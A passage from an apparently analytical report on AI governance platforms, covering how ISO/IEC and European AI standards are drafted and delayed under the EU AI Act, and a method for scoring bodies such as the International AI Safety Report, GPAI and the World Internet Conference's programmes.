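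Although the summaries have different readers, the same few hundred experts write, advise and review for all these bodies, and work on one summary takes time from another or from their own research. It also takes up government officials' time. A country with three officials working on AI may have to nominate an expert, comment on drafts and send a delegation to several meetings a year, while the United States or China can give each of these jobs to a different team.

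Some overlap is also useful in case one body loses support. The Report continued after the United States withdrew its support. If Britain stopped paying for it, the UN panel could take over some of the work, although it would probably have to soften or shorten the parts on the most extreme risks to make room for everything else in its mandate. A single body would be cheaper, but a hostile government could do more damage to it.

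On balance, two scientific reviews are not too many, as long as they keep to the division of subjects and are published at different times. The more serious problem is that more effort goes into reviewing evidence than into producing it. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the world has more than 40 frameworks and guidelines for governing AI, and that people rarely test whether they work. The panel also called for stronger independent evaluation, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. The institute network could supply some of this evaluation, since it already has the staff, shared methods and experience from three joint exercises. A fourth joint test would teach governments more than another summary of the first three.

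## From working group to published standard

Consensus standards are harder for companies to ignore than the advisory testing guidance from the network of government institutes. Buyers write standards into contracts, auditors certify companies against them, and in the European Union some have legal effect. Standards are therefore attractive for a new AI platform to promise, but few platforms can issue them.

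Most recognised international standards come from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), whose members are national standards bodies. EU law recognises three European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Anyone else can publish a document and call it a standard. According to ITU, the OECD's AI principles, which 47 governments support, are labelled the "first intergovernmental AI standard". They are a list of values and policies, and no auditor could certify a company against them.

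### Ways in for a platform

A platform can still get its work into a recognised body, and there are four common ways to do it.

Liaison status suits an international organisation with its own work programme. Under ISO and IEC rules, an organisation with the closest form of liaison can read a committee's documents, send experts to its working groups and propose new projects, but it can't vote.

National committees vote through their country's standards body. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, joined the British Standards Institution's committees in March 2026. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (WITNESS, 2026) describes how this gave the organisation a seat in both European and international work on AI. WITNESS has proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarking in a European draft on computer vision, but the draft is still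 unpublished and the proposals may not survive. WITNESS found that company representatives fill most of the seats because few public-interest groups can spare the time.

**A submitted draft** is a finished text that goes almost straight to a vote. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2021. The short procedure was enough because programmers had already been using and revising the format for about ten years.

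**A preparatory group** is a temporary body that a standards organisation sets up to work out what it should standardise. Outsiders can usually join.

For most AI platforms, the national committees are probably the best place to start, because individual members can join without waiting for anyone to recognise the platform. A platform with members in ten countries could have them take the same proposal to ten committees. But somebody has to attend for years, so the platform should budget for attendance as it would for research.

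### The stages at ISO and IEC

The rulebook for both organisations, the ISO/IEC Directives, divides a project into stages. The usual arrangements are as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Vote or comments | Usual length of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A country or liaison organisation proposes a project | Two-thirds of committee members voting must approve, and four or five must offer experts | 12 weeks |
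| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | The experts look for consensus, without a national vote | No fixed round |
| Committee | Countries on the committee review the draft | Written comments, sometimes in several rounds | 8–16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote on the draft | Two-thirds of committee members voting must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against | 12 weeks |
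| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | Same thresholds, with no further technical changes | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text | None | A few weeks |

Committees normally choose a limit of 18, 24 or 36 months for the whole project. The voting and comment rounds take 40 to 48 weeks in total if each happens once, so most of a three-year project is spent writing and answering comments. A committee can skip the approval vote if the enquiry produces no technical changes. It can also skip the committee stage, but it may then not hear serious objections until the draft is nearly finished.

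Because of these rounds, a conference cannot just announce a standard at its next meeting. Even a well-prepared draft needs several months of voting, and countries that dislike it can stop it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, written by the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, sets out how an organisation should manage its development or use of AI. The catalogue entry for the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), gives its due date as 26 August 2023. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023. The standard was published 87 days later, on 18 December, almost four months late. If the subcommittee had chosen the 36-month limit, the project would have started in August 2020 and taken about 40 months, which is respectable for a new subject.

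The choice of subject helped because ISO has a template for management standards, which sets the clause numbers and much of the wording. Its well-known standards on quality and information security use the same template. The subcommittee could therefore concentrate on what was specific to AI. Under the standard, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls that the organisation can apply.

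The ISO/IEC standard applies to organisations, not models, so nobody had to agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. It lets each organisation set its own objectives for AI, so a developer can be certified for running an orderly process even if outsiders would consider its risk threshold far too high. The Seoul commitments also let developers set their own thresholds.

Other standards bodies adopted the standard quickly. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical version, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), in July 2024, and ISO's catalogue entry (2023) also lists Danish, Swedish and Norwegian versions. A European version followed in 2026. BSI says its edition, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), has no technical differences from the previous one, and offers a refund to people who bought the new edition by mistake.

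National editions are weak evidence of use, since a standards body can reprint a text that nobody follows. Certificates are better evidence, because a company has to pay an auditor and change some of its paperwork. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Showing whether certification makes companies' systems safer would require comparing certified companies with uncertified ones.

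### The European committee's missed deadlines

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The technical detail is left to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has checked a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show themselves that they meet those duties.

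CEN and CENELEC gave the job to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they had set up in June 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| July 2026 | They publish the first of the requested standards |
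| 14 October 2026 | That standard gains legal effect |
| Early 2027 | Remaining standards expected |

*EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025, the month of the original deadline, that the work would probably take until 2026. The committee missed that deadline and a second one, whose date is unclear. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while slides about JTC 21's work for the Council of the EU give August 2026.

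Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the tight timetable, and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. He adds that the Act contains requirements that no international standard covers.

The timetable was probably the biggest problem. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The Commission allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards, and the law had no final text for the first 14. The standard that did appear took about 38 months from the request, close to what ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have taken. JTC 21 was not slow by the usual measures, at least on that standard.

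JTC 21 chose to take on some of the work. A newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC. There was a good argument for separate European texts, because ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Accordingly, the Estonian catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 lists no EU law that it supports (EVS, 2026). JTC 21 had to write a different management standard for the Act, even though the international one was already on sale.

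CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments, and each draft would still go to a public enquiry. If the result was positive, the committee would skip the formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

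National bodies can still reject a draft, which is the most important safeguard. But a technical objection raised during the enquiry may now have no effect until after companies have started using the standard. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought the smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus, and that some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation.

The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates its approval to June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website,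 shows drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee has also published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

The late standards helped delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council (2026) approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. People affected by hiring software, for example, will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

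EN 18286 took about three months to get from publication to the Official Journal. If the remaining standards are published in March 2027 and take as long, companies will have about five months to apply them before the new December deadline.

Who writes these texts is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't find out whom the experts represent. The European Commission replied that it monitors the drafting closely, with seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, but that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It added that it had no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standards met the legal requirements.

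This answer is weak for texts with legal effect. A secretary could compile a list of names and employers in a few days without delaying any drafts. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency on 27 November 2026 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### A temporary group on AI for health

ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, tried the preparatory route with its focus group on AI for health, which it set up with the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2018. A focus group can't approve standards, so it hands its documents to a permanent ITU study group, which decides whether to turn any of them into standards. But people from outside ITU's membership can join a focus group, so doctors and medical regulators could work directly with engineers.

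The group wrote about ethics, regulation, data, software development and ways of evaluating medical AI. Smaller teams dealt with particular uses, such as diagnosing tuberculosis or identifying snakes from photographs after a bite. The group closed in 2023, and ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization started a longer-term initiative to continue the work.

The working group's two best-known deliverables became WHO guidance, on ethics in 2021 and on regulation in 2023, rather than ITU standards. This uptake is still useful because a health ministry is more likely to consult the WHO than a telecommunications agency, and the guidance could appear without another series of technical votes. The founders would have missed this uptake if they had measured success only by the number of ITU standards.

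A closing date helps such a group because it makes members finish their documents. Five years was a long time to prepare, though, and medical AI changed considerably between 2018 and 2023. An AI safety platform that copied this arrangement should probably allow two years, name the permanent committee that will receive each draft, and ask that committee beforehand what it would accept.

### The World Internet Conference's Standards Program

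The World Internet Conference's AI committee has a Standards Program alongside its work on safety. Its record so far consists mainly of meetings and one report.

| Date | Participants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2024 | Nearly 40 | International standards, and preparations for the AI committee |
| 11 March 2025 | More than 50 | Framework and method for a report on AI standards |
| 11 June 2025 | More than 30 | Progress on the report |
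| 9 September 2025 | Dozens | Review of the draft report |
| 15 May 2026 | More than 30 | Agenda for 2026, and international standards for responsible AI |

The World Internet Conference's *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* (2025) came out at the Wuzhen summit that November, as planned. It surveys the AI standards work of standards bodies and major economies, identifies problems such as rapid technical change and the absence of poorer countries from that work, and recommends more cooperation. It may help a company understand what standards work is under way, but it is not a standard or a draft of one.

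Drafts may exist elsewhere. Reporting on the March seminar, China Daily (2025) says that two earlier seminars, in February and May 2024, had led to 16 projects in eight areas, including computing infrastructure and data handling. The accounts of the later meetings don't mention these projects. Some may have continued under another name at a Chinese or international standards body, in which case the programme deserves credit for them. A public list of where each of the 16 now stands would show whether any did.

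The May 2026 symposium did not produce a draft either. Speakers discussed regulation, industry practice and open-source software. The World Internet Conference (2026) said the symposium's results had laid "a solid foundation" for the committee's session at ITU's AI for Good summit in July.

The programme's function-output fit depends on whether it is meant to promote standards or develop them. It was still called the Standard Promotion Program in June 2025, according to China Daily (2025), and a survey and a series of seminars are a reasonable way to promote standards. If it is meant to develop them, it has yet to show an output. Founders should be clear about which they intend, because many people will assume that a "standards program" writes standards.

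The programme already has access to the right people. The British Standards Institution, ITU and the China Electronics Standardization Institute all took part in the March seminar. One speaker in June was vice-chair of an ITU working party and another was a registered expert with ISO, the IEC and ITU. They need a text to take to their committees. The programme could choose one narrow subject, such as the information a company should record about an AI incident, write ten pages on it and submit them through a national body. Even if the text were rejected, the members would learn more about international standards than they would from another survey.

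### Early standards and late ones

A standard published too early can make a bad method official. If a committee had approved the use of a single automated judge before the institutes' joint tests exposed its errors, companies could have reported misleading results and truthfully claimed to follow the standard. Because they had already paid for the old method, they would also have had a reason to oppose a correction. ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years.

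Late standards also cause problems, as the AI Act shows. Regulators postpone duties, or companies invent their own methods and later resist giving them up. Standards bodies cannot realistically wait for the science to settle when a model can be out of date within months.

The best time to write a standard depends on its subject. Vocabulary, record-keeping and the division of responsibilities change slowly, so a committee can safely standardize them early. Test methods for dangerous capabilities change quickly and should not be standardized until several laboratories have repeated them. This difference probably helps explain why the first standard for the AI Act was on quality management, while those on cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision are still drafts.

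Interim documents can help with the rest. ISO and the IEC publish technical specifications for subjects that are not ready for a full standard, and review them after three years. According to The Brussels Times, the European Commission has similarly proposed accepting interim outputs as support for conformity. It also wants to clarify when it can write "common specifications" itself if standards are late, and to cut the average development time to four years, which would still have been too slow for the AI Act's original timetable.

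The Commission had not requested standards for the general-purpose models that worry most safety researchers by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. It relies instead on a code of practice that developers can sign, although signing does not create the same presumption of compliance as following a standard. Starting with a code seems right for now, because officials can revise it faster than a standard and outsiders can influence it without years of committee work. The draft code drew almost 430 submissions in late 2024, according to ITU. A platform with a new test for deception or cyber capability should publish it, get laboratories in two or three countries to repeat it, and submit the result for the next revision of the code. If the method still works after a few generations of models, it will be ready for a technical specification.

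## Scoring the AI platforms

A reader can apply the climate auditors' method to AI platforms in a few days. All five bodies scored here get full marks on the basic score, mostly because it is so lenient. They differ more on three further tests: whether a body keeps producing work, whether the work would have existed without it, and whether anyone outside uses the work. The scores and grades are this reference's own, and a reader who disagrees with one can revise it by following the same steps.

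### The rules

The basic score takes four steps.

1. Write down up to three functions that the body claims for itself, and copy the sentence in which it claims each one. Do this before looking at any outputs.
2. List the outputs with the date on which each first appeared. A fuller version of an old report is not a new output. Leave out anything that is only planned, as Chan and colleagues did when they mapped the results of the 2014 climate summit.
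3. Link each output to one function. Seminars count as exchange between experts, and only a publication, dataset or test result counts as research.
4. Calculate the fit score, the share of functions with a fitting output, for each year and for the body's whole life.

The third step is deliberately stricter than the climate researchers' rules. Most disagreements will arise in the first and third steps, so a second person should repeat them without seeing the first person's answers.

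A body passes the continuity test if it has produced its main type of work in at least two consecutive calendar years. Similarly, Kuramochi and colleagues treated a climate initiative as inactive once it had produced nothing for two or more consecutive years. A report in December and another in January would pass the continuity test, so the exact dates still matter. The test covers only one of the three conditions for sustained research, so the auditor has to check the other two separately.

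Dates can show that some outputs are not additional. When Chan and colleagues assessed the Compact of Mayors, a climate agreement between cities, they credited it with a city's work only if the city had drawn up an emissions inventory or set a reduction target since joining. For an AI platform, the auditor can check whether the work began before the platform did, then ask what the platform supplied that the researchers could not easily have found elsewhere, such as money, access to a model or testers in several countries. The grades are "likely", "partly" and "unclear".

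The uptake test distinguishes using a platform's output from mentioning it. Use means repeating a test from the output, copying its definition into a law or relying on its findings for a decision. A news story, summary or panel discussion is only a mention. Citations by the platform itself, its staff or its host are self-citations and score nothing. A member government that tries out a tool has used it, but that government also belongs to the platform that made the tool, so the scoring table records use by members separately.

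### The World Internet Conference's programme, line by line

The AI Safety and Governance Program clearly has two functions, exchange and research. China Daily (2025) describes the program's parent committee as building "an international platform for AI exchange and cooperation". In March 2026, the World Internet Conference (2026) described the frontier-risk report as joint research and planned a yearly series based on it.

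| Date | Item | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January and 20 March 2025 | Seminars on the first report | Exchange |
| 14 April 2025 | *Governing AI for Good and for All* | Research |
| 20 June and 12 September 2025 | Seminars on the second report | Exchange |
| 8 November 2025 | *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | Research |
| November 2025 | *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* | Nothing, because it comes from the separate Standards Program |
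| 20 March 2026 | Symposium on the third report | Exchange |
| April 2026 | Eight reports released at a forum | Nothing, because other institutions wrote them |
| 15 July 2026 | Symposium on frontier AI risks | Unclear |
| 2–5 November 2026 | *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | Research |

The July symposium was probably one of the programme's own meetings, because Zeng Yi, the programme's co-lead, spoke there and its subject matches that of the third report. But Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* names the Conference as the organiser and doesn't mention the programme. The score is the same either way, because the March symposium already covers exchange in 2026.

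The programme has a fitting output for both functions in each year, so it scores 2 ÷ 2, or 1.00, in both 2025 and 2026. The 2025 score would fall to 0.50 if only new data counted as research. The first report relied heavily on members' case studies, and the second is mainly a review of existing work.

The choice of functions makes at least as much difference, and the programme's own texts can be interpreted in more than one way. In the preface to the second report, Zeng and colleagues call building a global framework a key task, with the aim of establishing "widely accepted governance frameworks and standards". Someone could fairly conclude that the programme promised to help write standards. The Conference also said the annual series would promote better governance practice, which sounds like a promise to influence policy.

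| Functions counted | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Research and exchange | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.00 |
| Research, exchange and standards | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Research, exchange and policy, if publishing recommendations is enough | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 |
| Research, exchange and policy, if someone has to act on them | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Research, standards and policy, if someone has to act on the recommendations | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

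The score can therefore fall by two-thirds without any change in what the programme did, so the auditor has to settle the functions before looking at the outputs. Otherwise, a sympathetic auditor would find two functions and a hostile one would find three others.

The first row is the fairest for this programme. The sentence about standards describes what the authors think the world needs, and the committee has assigned standards to another programme. An audit of the whole committee should include standards, and would give a score of 0.67, because the Standards Program has published a survey but no known standard.

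Influence on policy is a poor choice of function for any research body and is better left to the uptake test. If the auditor accepts recommendations as proof of influence, almost every think tank succeeds, but if the auditor requires a changed policy, the basic score duplicates the uptake test.

The programme passes on continuity only because of its third report. The first two both appeared in 2025, so an audit in October 2026 would have failed it. Anyone who wants to call the programme's research sustained would first need to read the third report and check that it covers what the March symposium promised.

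Additionality is only partial. The Conference set the deadlines and gathered comments from dozens of organisations, some of them foreign, which a single institute would have struggled to do. But the mostly Chinese writing group could have produced a similar review for another publisher. Some of the analysis also existed already. For example, the chart of rising AI incidents comes from the AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index 2025.

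### Who uses the outputs

A search for uptake should cover laws and official guidance, government papers, company safety policies and academic work. The auditor searches for each output's exact title in every language it appeared in. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, says the Standards Program's report came out in Chinese, so searching only for the English title could miss much of its uptake.

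When an auditor finds an output's title in a document, they should read the surrounding passage and judge whether a rule, method or argument would lose its support without the citation. If so, the citation counts as use; otherwise it is a mention. Two citations by the same ministry in the same month should usually count once.

In its notice, SESEC expects the Standards Program's report to spread responsible AI principles and offer valuable insights to policymakers, but it names nobody who has acted on them. Crediting this notice to the safety programme would also be a mistake. That programme has no documented outside use so far, and much of the published coverage of it comes from the Conference or from Zeng himself.

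The International AI Safety Report has attracted attention in several countries. Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, discussed the second edition at Fudan University in Shanghai within three weeks of its release. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, covered a seminar about it in Washington the week after it came out. Wiggin, a British law firm, summarised it in *International AI Safety Report published*. These mentions show that people in rival countries read the same text, which is a large part of what the governments at Bletchley Park wanted, but not that the report changed any government's decisions.

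In GPAI's 2023 annual report, the chair makes bigger claims for the experts' work, writing that some of it had been presented to the US Congress and the European Commission and had found its way into unnamed executive orders. A presentation to Congress counts only as a mention unless a member acts on it. According to the report, the G7 leaders also called on GPAI to support their Hiroshima Process, an effort to set rules for advanced AI, with practical projects. That request shows outside demand for future work, but not use of finished work. The best evidence of use is still the members' trial of the portal for small companies.

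The Partnership on AI's strongest evidence is NIST's citation of its report. The citation counts as modest use if NIST relied on the report for its own advice on documenting models, and as a mention if the report was one of many in a reading list. Deciding which applies requires checking the NIST document. The case studies on synthetic media come from organisations that support the framework, so they are closer to use by members.

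The network of government institutes has been the main user of its own work. For example, the testers changed the third joint test because of faults in the second, which is a good sign that the network is learning but doesn't show that others are using its work. Zeng and colleagues mention the joint testing in a list of American initiatives. Adan and colleagues examined all three tests in detail, but to study the network itself, and they did not apply its methods to other models.

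Searches of this kind will miss some uptake. An engineer may copy a test without crediting anyone, and laws rarely cite the reports that influenced them. Uptake also takes time, and hardly anyone could have used a November 2026 report by the end of that month. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that nobody used an output, especially in the first two years after its release.

### The five bodies compared

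In this table, "not searched" means that nobody has searched laws, company policies and journals for that body in the way just described. It does not mean that a search found nothing. The period runs to November 2026, except for GPAI, where it ends with the merger in 2024.

| Body | Functions counted | Fit score | Successive years of work | Additionality | Uptake outside the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
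| World Internet Conference's AI Safety and Governance Program | Research; exchange | 1.00 | 2025 and 2026 | Partly | None known; not searched |
| GPAI before its merger | Research; practical tools; international exchange | 1.00 | 2022 and 2023 | Partly | Use by four members; outside use claimed but not named; not searched |
| Partnership on AI | Research and guidance; bringing members together | 1.00 (provisional) | 2025 and 2026 | Likely for its report on AI assurance; otherwise unclear | Citation by NIST, according to the Partnership; not searched further |
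| International AI Safety Report | Reviewing evidence; informing governments | 1.00 | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Likely | Mentions; use not searched |
| Institute network | Joint tests; shared guidance | 1.00 overall, but 0.50 in both 2025 and 2026 | 2024 and 2025 for tests | Likely | Mentions; use not searched |

The Partnership's score is provisional because the list of its functions comes from a description of its main work, not from its founding text. Its promise to track summit commitments could count as a third function, which would lower its score to 0.67 until it publishes a first assessment.

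Every body gets full marks for fit, so the fit score doesn't help in choosing between them. GPAI is the clearest example, since it gets full marks even though its members gave up its separate structure after four years. They could not have foreseen this from the score, because it measures only whether a body of the right kind exists, not whether it is what its members need.

Yearly scores are more revealing, at least for the institute network. In 2025 it published joint tests but no shared guidance, and in 2026 it completed guidance but no known new test. Each year therefore scores 1 ÷ 2, although the two years combined score 1.00. Detailed accounts of the 2025 tests appeared in 2026, but the first-release rule doesn't count them as new tests. Without that rule, the network would score 1.00 for 2026, and an auditor might not notice that the testing had apparently stopped.

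The International AI Safety Report does best on the three further tests, largely because of its additionality. Many of its writers would surely have surveyed AI risk anyway, but they would have been much less likely to write a joint survey every year, with comments from the nominees of about 30 governments. The case for the network is similar. Singapore could have run prompts in ten languages on its own, but it would have had trouble finding reviewers who knew both the language and the local law in each place.

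GPAI's grade is "partly" because some of its projects, such as the trial of the small-firms portal, needed several governments, but a group of academics could have written some of its reports without GPAI. Someone with access to the project budgets might well raise or lower that grade.

### How an audit goes wrong

Auditors can easily count seminars as research, because conferences announce the two in much the same way. The World Internet Conference's programme held at least five meetings to prepare its three reports. Counting those meetings as research would raise its total from three outputs to at least eight, even though the meetings would have produced no research if the reports had never been published.

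According to GPAI's report, 80 people from 18 countries attended its workshop in Montreal in September 2023, proposed 44 initiatives and rated the event about 9 out of 10 on average. Five projects labelled as coming from the workshop then appeared in the plan for 2024, but all five still needed a member to fund them. The organisers cancelled the session on climate change, one of GPAI's four priorities, because too few people signed up. The workshop was useful for collecting ideas, and it belongs under exchange.

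Another mistake is to credit a platform with work that its members were doing anyway. In April 2026, the World Internet Conference (2026) announced eight research reports at a forum organised by its AI committee. Institutions such as ModelScope, China Telecom and Zhejiang University wrote them under a separate scheme for cooperation between think tanks. Some of the reports dealt with AI evaluation and security, and several of the institutions had also contributed people to the safety programme's second report. An auditor could easily add all eight to the programme's record by mistake, raising its total from three to 11. The forum usefully gave the reports an audience, but there is no sign that the safety programme commissioned or wrote any of them.

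Someone who looked only at the merged GPAI's current website might likewise credit GPAI with tools the OECD built on its own, such as its AI incidents database. Checking when and under whose name each tool first appeared prevents most such errors.

The opposite error is to assume that work a source doesn't mention didn't happen. The English summary of the 2026 Wuzhen summit in Science and Technology Daily leaves out the frontier report. An auditor who relied on that summary would have given the programme no credit for research in 2026, halved its score and failed it on continuity. The summit had a record 27 sub-forums, so a short news article was bound to leave things out.

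A change of name can have the same effect. Someone searching for the institute network's old name would get the impression that it had become inactive just before it finished its first guidance.

Before recording a zero, the auditor should therefore search under the body's old and new names and in its working languages, and write to its secretariat. Chan and colleagues received survey replies for nearly half of the 52 climate actions, so writing is worthwhile. If nobody answers, the auditor should enter "no evidence found", with the date and the places searched. After two years of such entries, the auditor can reasonably call the body inactive.

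### Why five cases give no success rate

All five AI platforms in the table received full scores, but they are there because they are well known and left plenty of documents to examine, so the scores don't show that AI platforms always succeed. A platform that a minister announced at a summit and then forgot would have left almost nothing to score, and few people would think to include it.

The five platforms were not chosen at random. Even if they had been, the share of all AI platforms that deserve full marks could be far below 100%. If it were only 55%, five chosen at random would all deserve full marks about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

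Calculating a success rate would require a complete list of the platforms. Someone could list every continuing body announced in Paris and New Delhi before knowing how any of them turned out, then score them all after two or three years, including those whose websites had disappeared.
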